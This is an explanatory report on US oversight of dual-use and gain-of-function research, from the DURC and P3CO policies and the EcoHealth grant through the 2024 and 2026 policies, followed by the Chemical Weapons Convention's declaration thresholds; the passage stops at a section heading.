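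If staff at the funding agency thought a proposal fell within the definition, they referred it to a group of HHS officials with expertise in subjects such as biosafety, law and ethics. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It then advised the agency, which could reject the advice.

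The group could review only what an agency sent it, and agencies had a lot of discretion in interpreting the phrase "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough. Yet NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, and advised its staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO took this as a sign that the original text needed clarifying.

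*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects. The count comes from ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies and that coordinated the reviews. Two were bird flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and that then fell under the 2014 pause. The review group approved both with changes in 2018, and NIAID released the money in 2019. The group received only two other projects in seven years, one in 2019 and one in 2024, and NIAID did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in either.

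HHS has given two accounts of the third project. In 2023 GAO reported that the group had found it acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. ASPR now states that the enhanced-pathogen part was not acceptable as proposed. In both accounts, this part of the work did not go ahead, but HHS does not publish the group's assessments, so outsiders can't tell what the group recommended.

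The figure of four is not directly comparable with the 200 to 300 NIH projects a year that involve listed agents, because most studies of anthrax or Ebola make nothing that could start a pandemic. The low count could mean that few scientists wanted to do experiments with that risk, that they redesigned their proposals to avoid review, or that funders failed to refer some proposals. HHS has not published the data that would distinguish between these explanations.

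### EcoHealth and the tenfold limit

In July 2016 NIH tried a numerical trigger on one grant. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, was studying the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people, and it passed some of the grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some of the experiments combined parts of different bat viruses. NIH staff decided that the 2014 pause did not apply, but they added a condition to the grant. If a combined virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent virus (one "log"), EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and notify NIH. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had proposed a limit of this kind.

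The condition looked easier to apply than the DURC policies, because nobody had to predict a result or imagine how a criminal might use it. It was also the main special safeguard on this part of the work, because the 15 listed agents included no coronavirus and NIH decided against a P3CO referral. NIH did not expect the research to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

The grant attracted attention because EcoHealth's work with the Wuhan laboratory had drawn the organization into the debate over the origin of COVID-19 (The Intercept, 2023). NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.

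In April 2018 EcoHealth sent NIH its report on the fourth year of the grant, which included data on how some combined viruses had grown in mice. The fifth-year report was due in September 2019 but did not reach NIH until August 2021, the month after NIH's head of outside research wrote to EcoHealth about its reporting requirements (Lauer 2021). That October NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the parent virus, and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately.

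EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had disclosed the relevant data in April 2018 and that NIH had not objected. It also argued that its figures measured copies of the virus's genetic material rather than infectious virus, and that the gap between the viruses had closed by the end of the experiment.

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the grant in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) and criticised both organisations. The auditors found that NIH had given EcoHealth limited guidance on complying with the condition, and had not followed up on the fifth-year report until nearly two years after it was due. EcoHealth said it had tried to file the report on time. The auditors confirmed that it had started a submission on NIH's website in July 2019, but found no evidence that it had finished the upload.

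They reported NIH's conclusion that EcoHealth should have notified it immediately, but did not assess the science or decide who was right about the virus. The finding that EcoHealth crossed the limit therefore rests on NIH's reading of the data. NIH had specified a number, but NIH and EcoHealth still disagreed about what to measure and when in the experiment to measure it. A usable limit would have needed to specify the test, the comparison and the day of measurement.

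The time limit was vague too. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH define the process and timeline for "immediate" notification. In July 2026, this was the only one of 15 recommendations that the office still listed as open.

NIH also could not independently check whether a virus had crossed the limit. It relied on EcoHealth, which relied on the laboratory in Wuhan. After the pandemic began, the laboratory stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific records NIH wanted.

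HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024, citing the late report and the failure to notify, among other things. In January 2025 it debarred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. The debarment was a severe penalty, but it came more than three years after NIH received the missing report, too late to help NIH respond to the experiment.

### The 2024 policy and its two categories

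In May 2024 OSTP published a single policy to replace the DURC policies and P3CO, and gave institutions a year to prepare. Officials called it the DURC/PEPP policy, after "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It sorted risky research into two categories.

Category 1 was a wider version of DURC. The agent list grew from 15 entries to all select agents and toxins plus some other high-risk pathogens, and the list of effects grew from seven to nine. Researchers and institutions would still make the first decisions, and the funder would review them.

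Category 2 replaced P3CO and lowered the threshold from pathogens likely to be "highly virulent" to those likely to cause "moderate to severe disease", in the new definition quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also added experiments that weaken people's existing immunity. The definition applied regardless of the starting organism, so a project that began with a harmless strain could still be covered.

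The 2024 policy also had researchers and their institutions assess a Category 2 project before the funder and its parent department did. Under P3CO, the formal process had begun with the funder. The NSABB found in a January 2023 draft, described in Ripon Advance's *McMorris Rodgers*, that this gave researchers and their institutions too small a role in identifying risky work. In principle, the change gave the first assessment to the people who knew the experiment best, but they also wanted to carry it out.

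The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 20 January President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that were not yet in force, and institutions did not know whether to keep preparing. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

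Gillum and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the 2024 policy. HHS was more careful, telling GAO that the policy was suspended until OSTP revised or replaced it. The difference confused laboratories, since a policy awaiting replacement might still apply. Individual agencies also issued their own instructions. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken 2025, updated in July) mentions separate Department of Agriculture guidance for farm researchers. OSTP's replacement appeared on 28 July 2026 (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), almost 11 months after the order's deadline.

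### What biosafety staff thought of it

Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a workshop in Reno, Nevada, on 10 and 11 October 2024 to ask people who would have to apply the 2024 policy what they thought of it. The 45 participants were biosafety officers, compliance managers, scientists and others from universities, medical research institutes and federal laboratories. The researchers invited them through professional networks and chose them for variety. Participants spent one day on DURC and one on enhanced pathogens, in 16 small-group discussions and two sessions for the whole group. The researchers promised them anonymity, recorded the sessions, and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

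Most participants supported the aim of the policy, but many could not work out what it covered. They asked how to interpret "directly" in "could be directly misapplied", and how likely an outcome had to be before one could "reasonably" anticipate it. One suggested borrowing the language of intelligence agencies, which attach a level of confidence to each assessment. Others wanted real case studies of what had gone wrong, partly to help them explain the extra work to scientists.

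Participants also complained about a lack of help. They did not know who would inspect them or what a risk mitigation plan should contain. One had asked the White House for more guidance on a related policy about ordering DNA. An official replied that none was coming and asked to hear what the institution ended up doing.

Some of these worries rest on misreadings of the policy. One participant feared having to review every experiment that changed which hosts *E. coli* can infect, but ordinary *E. coli* was not on the Category 1 list. Another said that the policy dealt only with human disease, which was true of Category 2, but Category 1 included the select agents that threaten crops and livestock. Such misreadings by experienced staff are arguably better evidence of unclear drafting than their complaints about it.

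The confusion over mitigation plans is more surprising, because institutions had been required to write them since 2015. Perhaps many participants had never needed one, since few of their projects had counted as DURC. The researchers don't report how many had direct experience of a DURC decision.

Participants also doubted that the policy would make anyone safer. Some called it "performative" and compared it to airport security. One predicted that lead researchers would become "wordsmiths" who described their projects to avoid review. Several wanted binding regulation with fines, and pointed out that a policy tied to federal money would not cover anyone who worked without it.

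The study is good evidence of what compliance staff found hard to understand, but it can't show how the policy would have worked. The workshop took place seven months before the policy's effective date, when funding agencies had not yet explained their procedures. The participants were a hand-picked group whose workload the policy would have affected, and the researchers do not say how many held each view.

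### Risky work missed and safe work delayed

The workshop produced the two main criticisms of these rules, that they let dangerous research through and that they wasted the time of people doing safe research.

The first criticism concerns the lead researcher, who made the first assessment under the DURC policies. The lead researcher wanted to do the experiment and usually understood it better than anyone on the committee. Gillum and colleagues cite a study by Basbug and colleagues, who found that researchers with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. A committee could correct an honest mistake about the seven effects, but it would have more trouble if the researcher's description left out inconvenient details.

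The agent list also left gaps. The DURC policies did not cover the bat coronaviruses in the EcoHealth grant, no matter how the researchers described the work. Updating lists is especially slow for new diseases. HHS officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories during the pandemic. Private research was another gap. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that the private sector conducts about a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

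It is hard to say how much harm these gaps have done. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely resulted from this kind of research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed could not name one either. The eighth was certain that COVID-19 was an example, which is a minority view.

The second criticism is that universities had to run a committee, train staff and review projects without extra money. The Congressional Research Service also notes the argument that heavier rules could drive research to countries with weaker ones. How much this matters depends partly on what the research is worth. GAO's eight experts disagreed about that too, splitting evenly on whether gain-of-function research had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

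Both criticisms can be correct, because an agent list is a crude guide to the danger of an experiment. A harmless study of Ebola goes to a committee for a first look, while a risky study of an unlisted virus isn't covered. The list of effects helps screen out the harmless study, but it requires someone to predict what the experiment will produce, and it doesn't extend the rules to unlisted viruses. A longer agent list, as in the 2024 policy, would have covered more risky studies but also sent more safe ones for review.

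One workshop participant said that staff need a list for guidance, but that once there is a list, people treat everything outside it as acceptable. P3CO avoided that problem by defining the danger in general terms, but it left each agency to decide what "reasonably anticipated" meant, and it produced four referrals.

Better data would at least show how large each error was. The twice-yearly reports to the White House contained the most useful figures: how many projects used a listed agent, how many of them might produce a listed effect, and how many were found to be dual-use research of concern. If only one project in a hundred was found to be of concern, either the reviews were catching little for the effort or the committees were too lenient. In January 2026 GAO recommended that HHS publish key information about its risk reviews, including their outcomes and the number of higher-risk projects.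 HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

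## The 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research: outcomes and signed attestations

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced DURC and P3CO. OSTP approved it on 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. The policy has no list of agents. A scientist who wants federal money for any life sciences project must decide whether the work could make a biological agent more dangerous and sign a statement of the answer.

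The policy also bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the most worrying category. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition of such research. A separate part, which depends mainly on who does the research and where, bars funding for work in "countries of concern", or by institutions and people of concern elsewhere abroad.

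### Any agent, seven outcomes

The seven outcomes that define DGOF research are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. They include making an agent more harmful and re-creating an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

The larger change is that the new policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or "other living organism", spoil food or supplies, or damage natural resources. The 2012 and 2014 policies applied to 15 named agents. Those did not include the bat coronaviruses in EcoHealth's grant, which would now need an assessment.

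The seven outcomes alone would cover a great deal of ordinary biology. Some viruses infect only bacteria, and researchers often change which bacteria they infect, partly in the hope of treating infections. Because bacteria are living organisms, this counts as changing an agent's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The work stays out of the banned category only because banned research must also meet a second condition, that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

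The policy defines these consequences as substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses involving a farm commodity. It sets no threshold in deaths, admissions or dollars. The consequences can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge itself, such as a published method that a criminal could follow.

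According to a footnote, whoever classifies a project should also weigh the possible harm against how much the research would help to develop vaccines and treatments. Two equally dangerous experiments might therefore fall into different categories because one is more likely to lead to a vaccine.

### Barred, reviewable or outside the policy

How likely the outcome is decides whether the government may pay for the work.

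| Chance of a listed outcome that could have serious consequences | Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| The research seeks it, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it | DGOF | Barred |
| Relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential DGOF | Possible after independent review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | No special restriction |

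The middle standard depends on what people with relevant expertise would generally expect, so a researcher's own optimism is no defence. It also settles part of the argument over what "reasonably anticipated" meant under P3CO. It requires a non-trivial likelihood, not high confidence, so an outcome can meet the standard even if it is less likely than not.

However, the policy does not define "substantial risk". Two scientists might agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible but disagree about whether that risk is only non-trivial, which would send the project to review, or substantial, which would make it ineligible for federal money.

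The standard also separates likelihood from severity. Most experts would probably call a one-in-a-thousand chance highly unlikely, so an experiment with that chance of producing a pandemic strain would arguably fall outside the policy. Yet its expected harm could be far greater than that of an experiment likely to cause a small outbreak. A sensible committee might still send the pandemic experiment for review, but the text does not clearly require this.

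The definition of a "risk mitigation plan" is also confusing. Researchers with a potential DGOF project must write one, yet under the definition it is not a plan for carrying out DGOF or potential DGOF research. The most plausible reading is that the plan must change the experiment until the danger is gone. The review body would then be checking a redesign rather than giving permission to take a known risk.

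### One proposal, from signature to award

Suppose the laboratory with the vial of plague wants NIH money to test a new antibiotic. It isn't trying to produce resistant bacteria, but bacteria exposed to a drug sometimes become resistant, and making an agent resistant to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes.

Before applying, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the decision in writing. If she decides that it meets neither, she signs a negative attestation. Most biologists will probably do this and take no further steps. Under the 2014 policy, a project without a listed agent left no such record.

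This researcher thinks her project may be potential DGOF, so she and the university's institutional review entity must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before she applies. The entity is a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

A designated official at the university then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that it has evaluated the project and that the researcher has classified it correctly, so it is answerable for her judgement as well as its own.

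NIH checks the attestations, including negative ones, on every proposal it is considering for funding and looks for risky work the applicants missed. If the antibiotic project is a serious candidate for funding, the researcher and the committee must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to rule out DGOF research. It may also restrict access to the laboratory, tighten cybersecurity or require the researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper.

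The full assessment and the plan go to a single government-wide review body, which should answer within 90 calendar days where practicable. For public health or agricultural emergencies and work critical to national security, officials can request a review within 30 days. The policy describes the body as "independent third-party", though the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It should still be more independent than the P3CO group, whose members all came from HHS, NIH's parent department.

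The body makes a "final recommendation", and NIH makes the funding decision. The policy does not make clear whether NIH could fund a project against the body's advice. If the laboratory gets the award, its committee must review the project at least once a year and send any change in the mitigation plan to NIH for approval. The select agent rules still apply in full, so the laboratory must also be registered under them.

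### A result nobody expected

A project can become DGOF research after it has begun, because the definition covers research that achieves a listed outcome even if nobody sought it. Suppose a routine test suggests that the plague culture now resists a standard treatment, and the researcher thinks the consequences could be serious. She must stop work immediately and notify the university's designated official, its review committee and NIH within 24 hours. The duty applies as soon as the research "may meet" the definition, so she can't wait for confirmation. Stopping work may also prevent her from running the test that would provide it.

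A less alarming case is a funded project that nobody had flagged but that starts to look like potential DGOF. The researcher should halt it, prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis with the committee and inform the funder, but the policy sets no fixed deadline. The requirement is also worded very loosely, since it covers research that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research".

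The 2026 policy's 24-hour limit is clearer than the "immediate" notice that NIH required of EcoHealth, but the policy is less clear about when a result is serious enough to report. It sets no numerical threshold, whereas EcoHealth had a tenfold limit, though that was open to dispute. A researcher must first recognise that a result may be dangerous, and the policy does not specify when she should have recognised it.

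A scientist who honestly misread her data could lose her funding, because the penalties cover failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research. The policy also sets no deadline for the funder's reply after a report, no procedure for restarting the work and no rule for disposing of an organism that already exists. Agency guidance could supply these.

### Audits, false claims and lost funding

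The easiest way to avoid the process is to sign a negative attestation. As a check, the review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations annually". The policy sets a maximum and no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of grant applications a year. Even if the body looked only at serious candidates for funding, auditing a quarter of them across all agencies could mean thousands of files. The body also has to review the risky proposals, so it will probably audit far fewer than a quarter.

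Even a small random sample of negative attestations would let auditors estimate how many are wrong. If they checked 500 and found five wrong, they could estimate that about 1% of all negative attestations were wrong. Nobody could make such an estimate from P3CO's four referrals. Auditors who only review documents can catch a researcher who misapplied the definition, but they are unlikely to catch one who left the risky experiment out of the proposal.

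The policy also makes it financially riskier to sign a false attestation. Within 180 days, agencies should add a term to life sciences awards in which recipients confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A false statement must be material to create liability under the Act, and the new term is meant to make materiality easier to prove.

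Private citizens can sue under the same act on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who knows an attestation was false therefore has a financial reason to come forward. The act covers reckless statements and deliberate lies, but not honest mistakes. Because the policy's definitions are so loose, government lawyers may struggle to prove that a researcher knew her classification was wrong.

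An agency can penalize a violation by revoking current awards and making the researcher or institution ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, the length of EcoHealth's debarment. It may also treat a researcher's violation as her employer's. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (Mondaq, 2026), a lawyer's analysis for the firm Butler Snow, advises institutions to start preparing before the guidance comes out, because they must screen all their life sciences research, not just the projects they already consider risky.

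### Private money and research on computers

The ban covers only federal money, so a university could still carry out DGOF research with a grant from a private foundation. But if it also receives federal life sciences funding, it must have a system for identifying such work and must report that work once a year to its main federal funder.

This yearly report is the policy's clearest example of capability-based notification, because the university does not have to ask permission or wait for a review. It may come too late, since an experiment could start and finish between reports. The agencies include the information in their own annual reports to the White House but treat it as proprietary business information where appropriate, so the public may never see it.

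The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, but does not require it. Failing to do so may affect their later eligibility for federal grants and contracts, but this would not matter to a company that never plans to apply. According to a footnote, stopping all DGOF research in the United States would require further legislation. A working group of federal agencies will consider measures for privately funded research.

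The other large exception is for research done purely on computers, which biologists call *in silico* research. Scientists may build models and software, and use them to design new forms of biological agents, without breaching the ban unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design and the work would meet either definition. OSTP will convene a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for banning AI from hazardous biological projects.

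This exception has good reasons behind it, since most computational biology is harmless and a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. But the policy also counts information hazards as serious consequences, and a working design for a dangerous virus would clearly be an information hazard. If a federally funded laboratory both designs and makes the virus, the policy covers the making, but if one group publishes the design and a privately funded company makes the virus, the ban may cover neither step.

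### The deadlines

The policy set three main deadlines, counted from 20 July.

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The single review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | The lists of entities of concern, and agencies' guidance to research institutions |
| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Each department's implementation guidance, the institutions' committees and designated officials, and the new terms in awards |

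Guidance appears twice because the policy gives two deadlines for it. Perhaps agencies were supposed to explain the rules to universities within 120 days and finish changing their own procedures within 180. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions only the 120-day deadline.

The difference affects projects that are already paused. NIH had flagged them as potential DGOF under the May 2025 executive order, and they stay paused until the review body and the guidance are in place. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the pause lasts until NIH has set its own implementation requirements.

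There is little public evidence of what happened at the first two deadlines. In a newsletter dated 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy without mentioning a review body, agency guidance or lists of entities. The entry is one paragraph about the July text, so these omissions do not show that agencies were late.

The text is also inconsistent about which institutions need a committee. One passage requires one only at institutions whose research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. A small college with a single grant in plant genetics can't tell whether it must find five qualified people to form a committee.

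### Whether people can apply the line consistently

On a web page about the policy, ASPR describes it as "a single, clear standard" in place of "complex and subjective policies". The policy is certainly more unified, with one set of definitions and one review body for all agencies, but its clarity is much more doubtful.

Some supporters of the policy think it has to be somewhat vague. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the review of grey areas because no list could cover everything biologists might do. The bat coronaviruses in the EcoHealth grant are a good example. But he also describes research in the seven categories as "henceforth prohibited", although the policy bars it only if serious consequences could follow. If a virologist who supports the policy can leave out that condition, a nervous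 university administrator might too, and block harmless work.

Critics expect this kind of confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thought the policy was intended to chill infectious disease research in general. ASPR denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. Lipsitch's criticism carries more weight because he wanted tighter rules and still found these hard to interpret.

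The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous and objects to combining broad definitions with high penalties. The complaint is fair, since the distinction depends on an undefined "substantial risk", though the society's members do this research and have an interest in lighter rules. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that some infectious disease and biosafety experts also fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. All of these critics responded within about a week of the policy's release, before agencies had explained how they would apply it.

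Researchers may flag too many projects or too few, and it is hard to predict which. Universities worried about the penalties may flag every doubtful project and overwhelm the review body, while a researcher in a hurry may sign a negative attestation to avoid the delay. The review body can make its own decisions consistent, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which HHS never did for P3CO. If the reports are detailed enough, they could supply the case studies that biosafety staff asked for at the Reno workshop. But thousands of researchers will each make the first classification separately, and the body may examine few of the negative classifications closely.

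RAND's September 2026 working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use to review DGOF research. Such criteria would restore some of the predictability of a list, but probably also some of its gaps. For example, a numerical threshold for transmissibility would make two universities more likely to classify the same experiment the same way, but a project just below the threshold might escape review even if other facts made it dangerous.

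## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declaring what a plant makes and could make

The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on numerical thresholds since it came into force in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires governments to report every year on civilian plants that make more than a stated quantity of certain chemicals, or that could be adapted to make them. The reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose Technical Secretariat inspects some of the plants.

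The treaty has 193 member states. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), the four states outside it in September 2025 were Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, so the OPCW's routine work is increasingly in industry.

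### A ban on purposes, and lists for checking it

Under Article II of the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as domestic riot control.

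Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical when a water company stores it to treat drinking water, but a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb. The quantity test matters because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory that holds several tonnes of nerve agent fails the test even if it claims to be testing gas masks.

The criterion can't go out of date, since it covers chemicals nobody has invented yet. But it would work poorly as a trigger for reporting. A government planning to make weapons would not declare its intention, and a duty to declare every toxic chemical would cover the chlorine used in swimming pools. The treaty therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Article II, as reproduced by Lewik, describes the scheduled precursors (ingredients) as those "identified for the application of verification measures". The schedules determine what governments must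 declare, but a chemical on none of them can still be a weapon.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. It also contains the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, which are on the US select agent list too. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals are made in large quantities by industry. One is phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics.

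### Thresholds and deadlines

Article VI sets out the duty to declare civilian activity, and Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex give the details. Three of these parts cover one schedule each, and the fourth covers "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), which make no scheduled chemicals.

| Category | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Past activity due | Anticipated activity due |
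|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at a facility for protective work or a state's single small-scale facility; 100 g at other permitted facilities | All declared facilities | 90 days after the year ends | 90 days before the year starts |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 90 days after | 60 days before |
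| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 90 days after | 60 days before |
| OCPF, organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Update 90 days after | None |
| OCPF, an organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Update 90 days after | None |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to production, processing and consumption, so a factory that only buys and uses a Schedule 2 chemical may have to declare it. The thresholds for Schedule 3 and OCPFs apply only to production. The Convention also bars any state from holding more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

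*Thresholds*, by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes the inspection threshold as generally ten times the declaration threshold. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2, but a Schedule 3 site becomes open to inspection at less than seven times the declaration threshold, and most OCPFs become both declarable and inspectable at 200 tonnes. The gap matters most for small producers of Schedule 2 chemicals, who have to file a declaration but need not expect an inspection.

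### A plant that makes 0.8, 6 and 12 tonnes

A hypothetical British company makes a Schedule 2B chemical as a dye ingredient, producing 0.8 tonnes in 2026, 6 tonnes in 2027 and 12 tonnes in 2028. Part VII of the annex contains the rules for this chemical, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the full text.

The 0.8 tonnes are below the 1-tonne threshold, so the OPCW does not learn the plant's name on the basis of that output alone. The company must still report the amount to the British authorities, because every state must declare its national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, and the UK has set no minimum quantity below which companies need not report. The OPCW receives a single British total for the chemical, which includes the 0.8 tonnes.

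In autumn 2026 the company expects to make 6 tonnes the following year. Anticipated production counts towards the threshold, so the UK must declare the site about two months before the year begins. If the order comes in after that deadline, the declaration must reach the OPCW at least five days before the work starts. The declaration gives the site's owner and address, the plant's main activities, its capacity for making the chemical, how much the company expects to make and when, and what the chemical is for. The site is now on record but is not open to routine inspection.

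A year later the company forecasts 12 tonnes. The inspection threshold also counts anticipated production, so the site becomes open to inspection before it has made more than 10 tonnes. New sites of this kind should receive a first inspection within a year. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* counts that year from the initial declaration, but this plant's initial declaration came a year before it was open to inspection, so the sensible reading is to count from the forecast of 12 tonnes.

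If production falls back to 0.8 tonnes in 2029, the site remains declarable and inspectable until the end of 2031, because both thresholds cover the previous three calendar years. The company therefore cannot avoid an inspection by cutting production for a few months. Splitting production between three buildings on the site would not help either, since in UK practice the quantities from all the plants on one site count together.

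One weakness is that the declaration covers production capacity only once actual or expected activity has crossed the threshold. The plant that made 0.8 tonnes in 2026 may have had the same equipment as the plant that made 12 tonnes two years later. A plant that could make 50 tonnes of the chemical but makes 0.8 need not tell the OPCW about its unused capacity.

### Plants that make nothing on the schedules

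The rules on OCPFs partly fill this gap. They apply to sites that make "discrete organic chemicals", which NACWC defines as all carbon compounds except carbon oxides, carbon sulphides and metal carbonates. The class includes ingredients for paint, medicines and pesticides, but sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

Such a product need not be suspicious. Governments declare these sites because the reactors, pipework and staff might be able to make something else. In the US rules, reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the stated purpose is "to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors". Of the duties described so far, this one comes closest to depending on capability alone. A vial of plague is dangerous in itself, and a DURC review concerned what a particular experiment might produce, but an OCPF is declarable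 even if its owner has never considered making anything harmful.

The declaration threshold is lower for chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because many chemical weapons contain at least one of these elements. A plant that already handles such chemicals safely is presumably easier to convert to weapons production.

Tonnage is a crude measure of how easily a plant could be converted, though. The 200-tonne rule covers a huge plant built to make one simple product, which may be almost impossible to adapt, but it can miss a small plant that changes its product every few weeks and may need little work. The rule also leaves out plants that make chlorine, because chlorine is not a carbon compound, even though OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns from helicopters.

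OCPF declarations also contain much less than declarations for scheduled chemicals. They give a site's location, its main activities and roughly how many relevant plants it has, but do not have to name the products. NACWC says that companies file an OCPF declaration once and then update it annually, whereas for scheduled chemicals they declare both past and projected activity. The OPCW therefore knows least about the plants that governments declare only because of what they could make. Asking for more would create a lot of work, because there are so many of these plants. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared OCPF production, compared with nine for Schedule 2 and none for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

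### From the company to The Hague

The treaty binds states, so each government must pass a law requiring its companies to supply the information. In Britain this is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. It applies to companies, universities and individuals, and also obliges them to let OPCW inspectors in.

The dye company first checks its chemicals and quantities against the schedules. It classifies itself, but against a published list, so the task is closer to counting vials than to judging whether an experiment is dangerous. The company then enters its figures in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, a team in the energy department that deals with about 350 organisations a year. The authority compiles the national declaration and sends it to the OPCW through an encrypted exchange system. It sent the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days before the deadline.

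US practice is similar, but the rules distinguish between a "declaration" and a "report". Companies that only import or export scheduled chemicals may have to file a report. Under Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, the government uses these reports to calculate national totals and does not pass the company's details to the OPCW. Many of these exports also need a US licence.

The national authority is the part of this chain most likely to fail. The OPCW doesn't get figures directly from companies, so if a government lacks the law or staff to collect them, the OPCW may receive nothing. Of the 24 states taking part in a UN conference on a Middle East weapons-free zone, the OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive legislation to implement the treaty, five with partial legislation and five with none. Two of those last five had not joined the treaty.

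### Late declarations and missing ones

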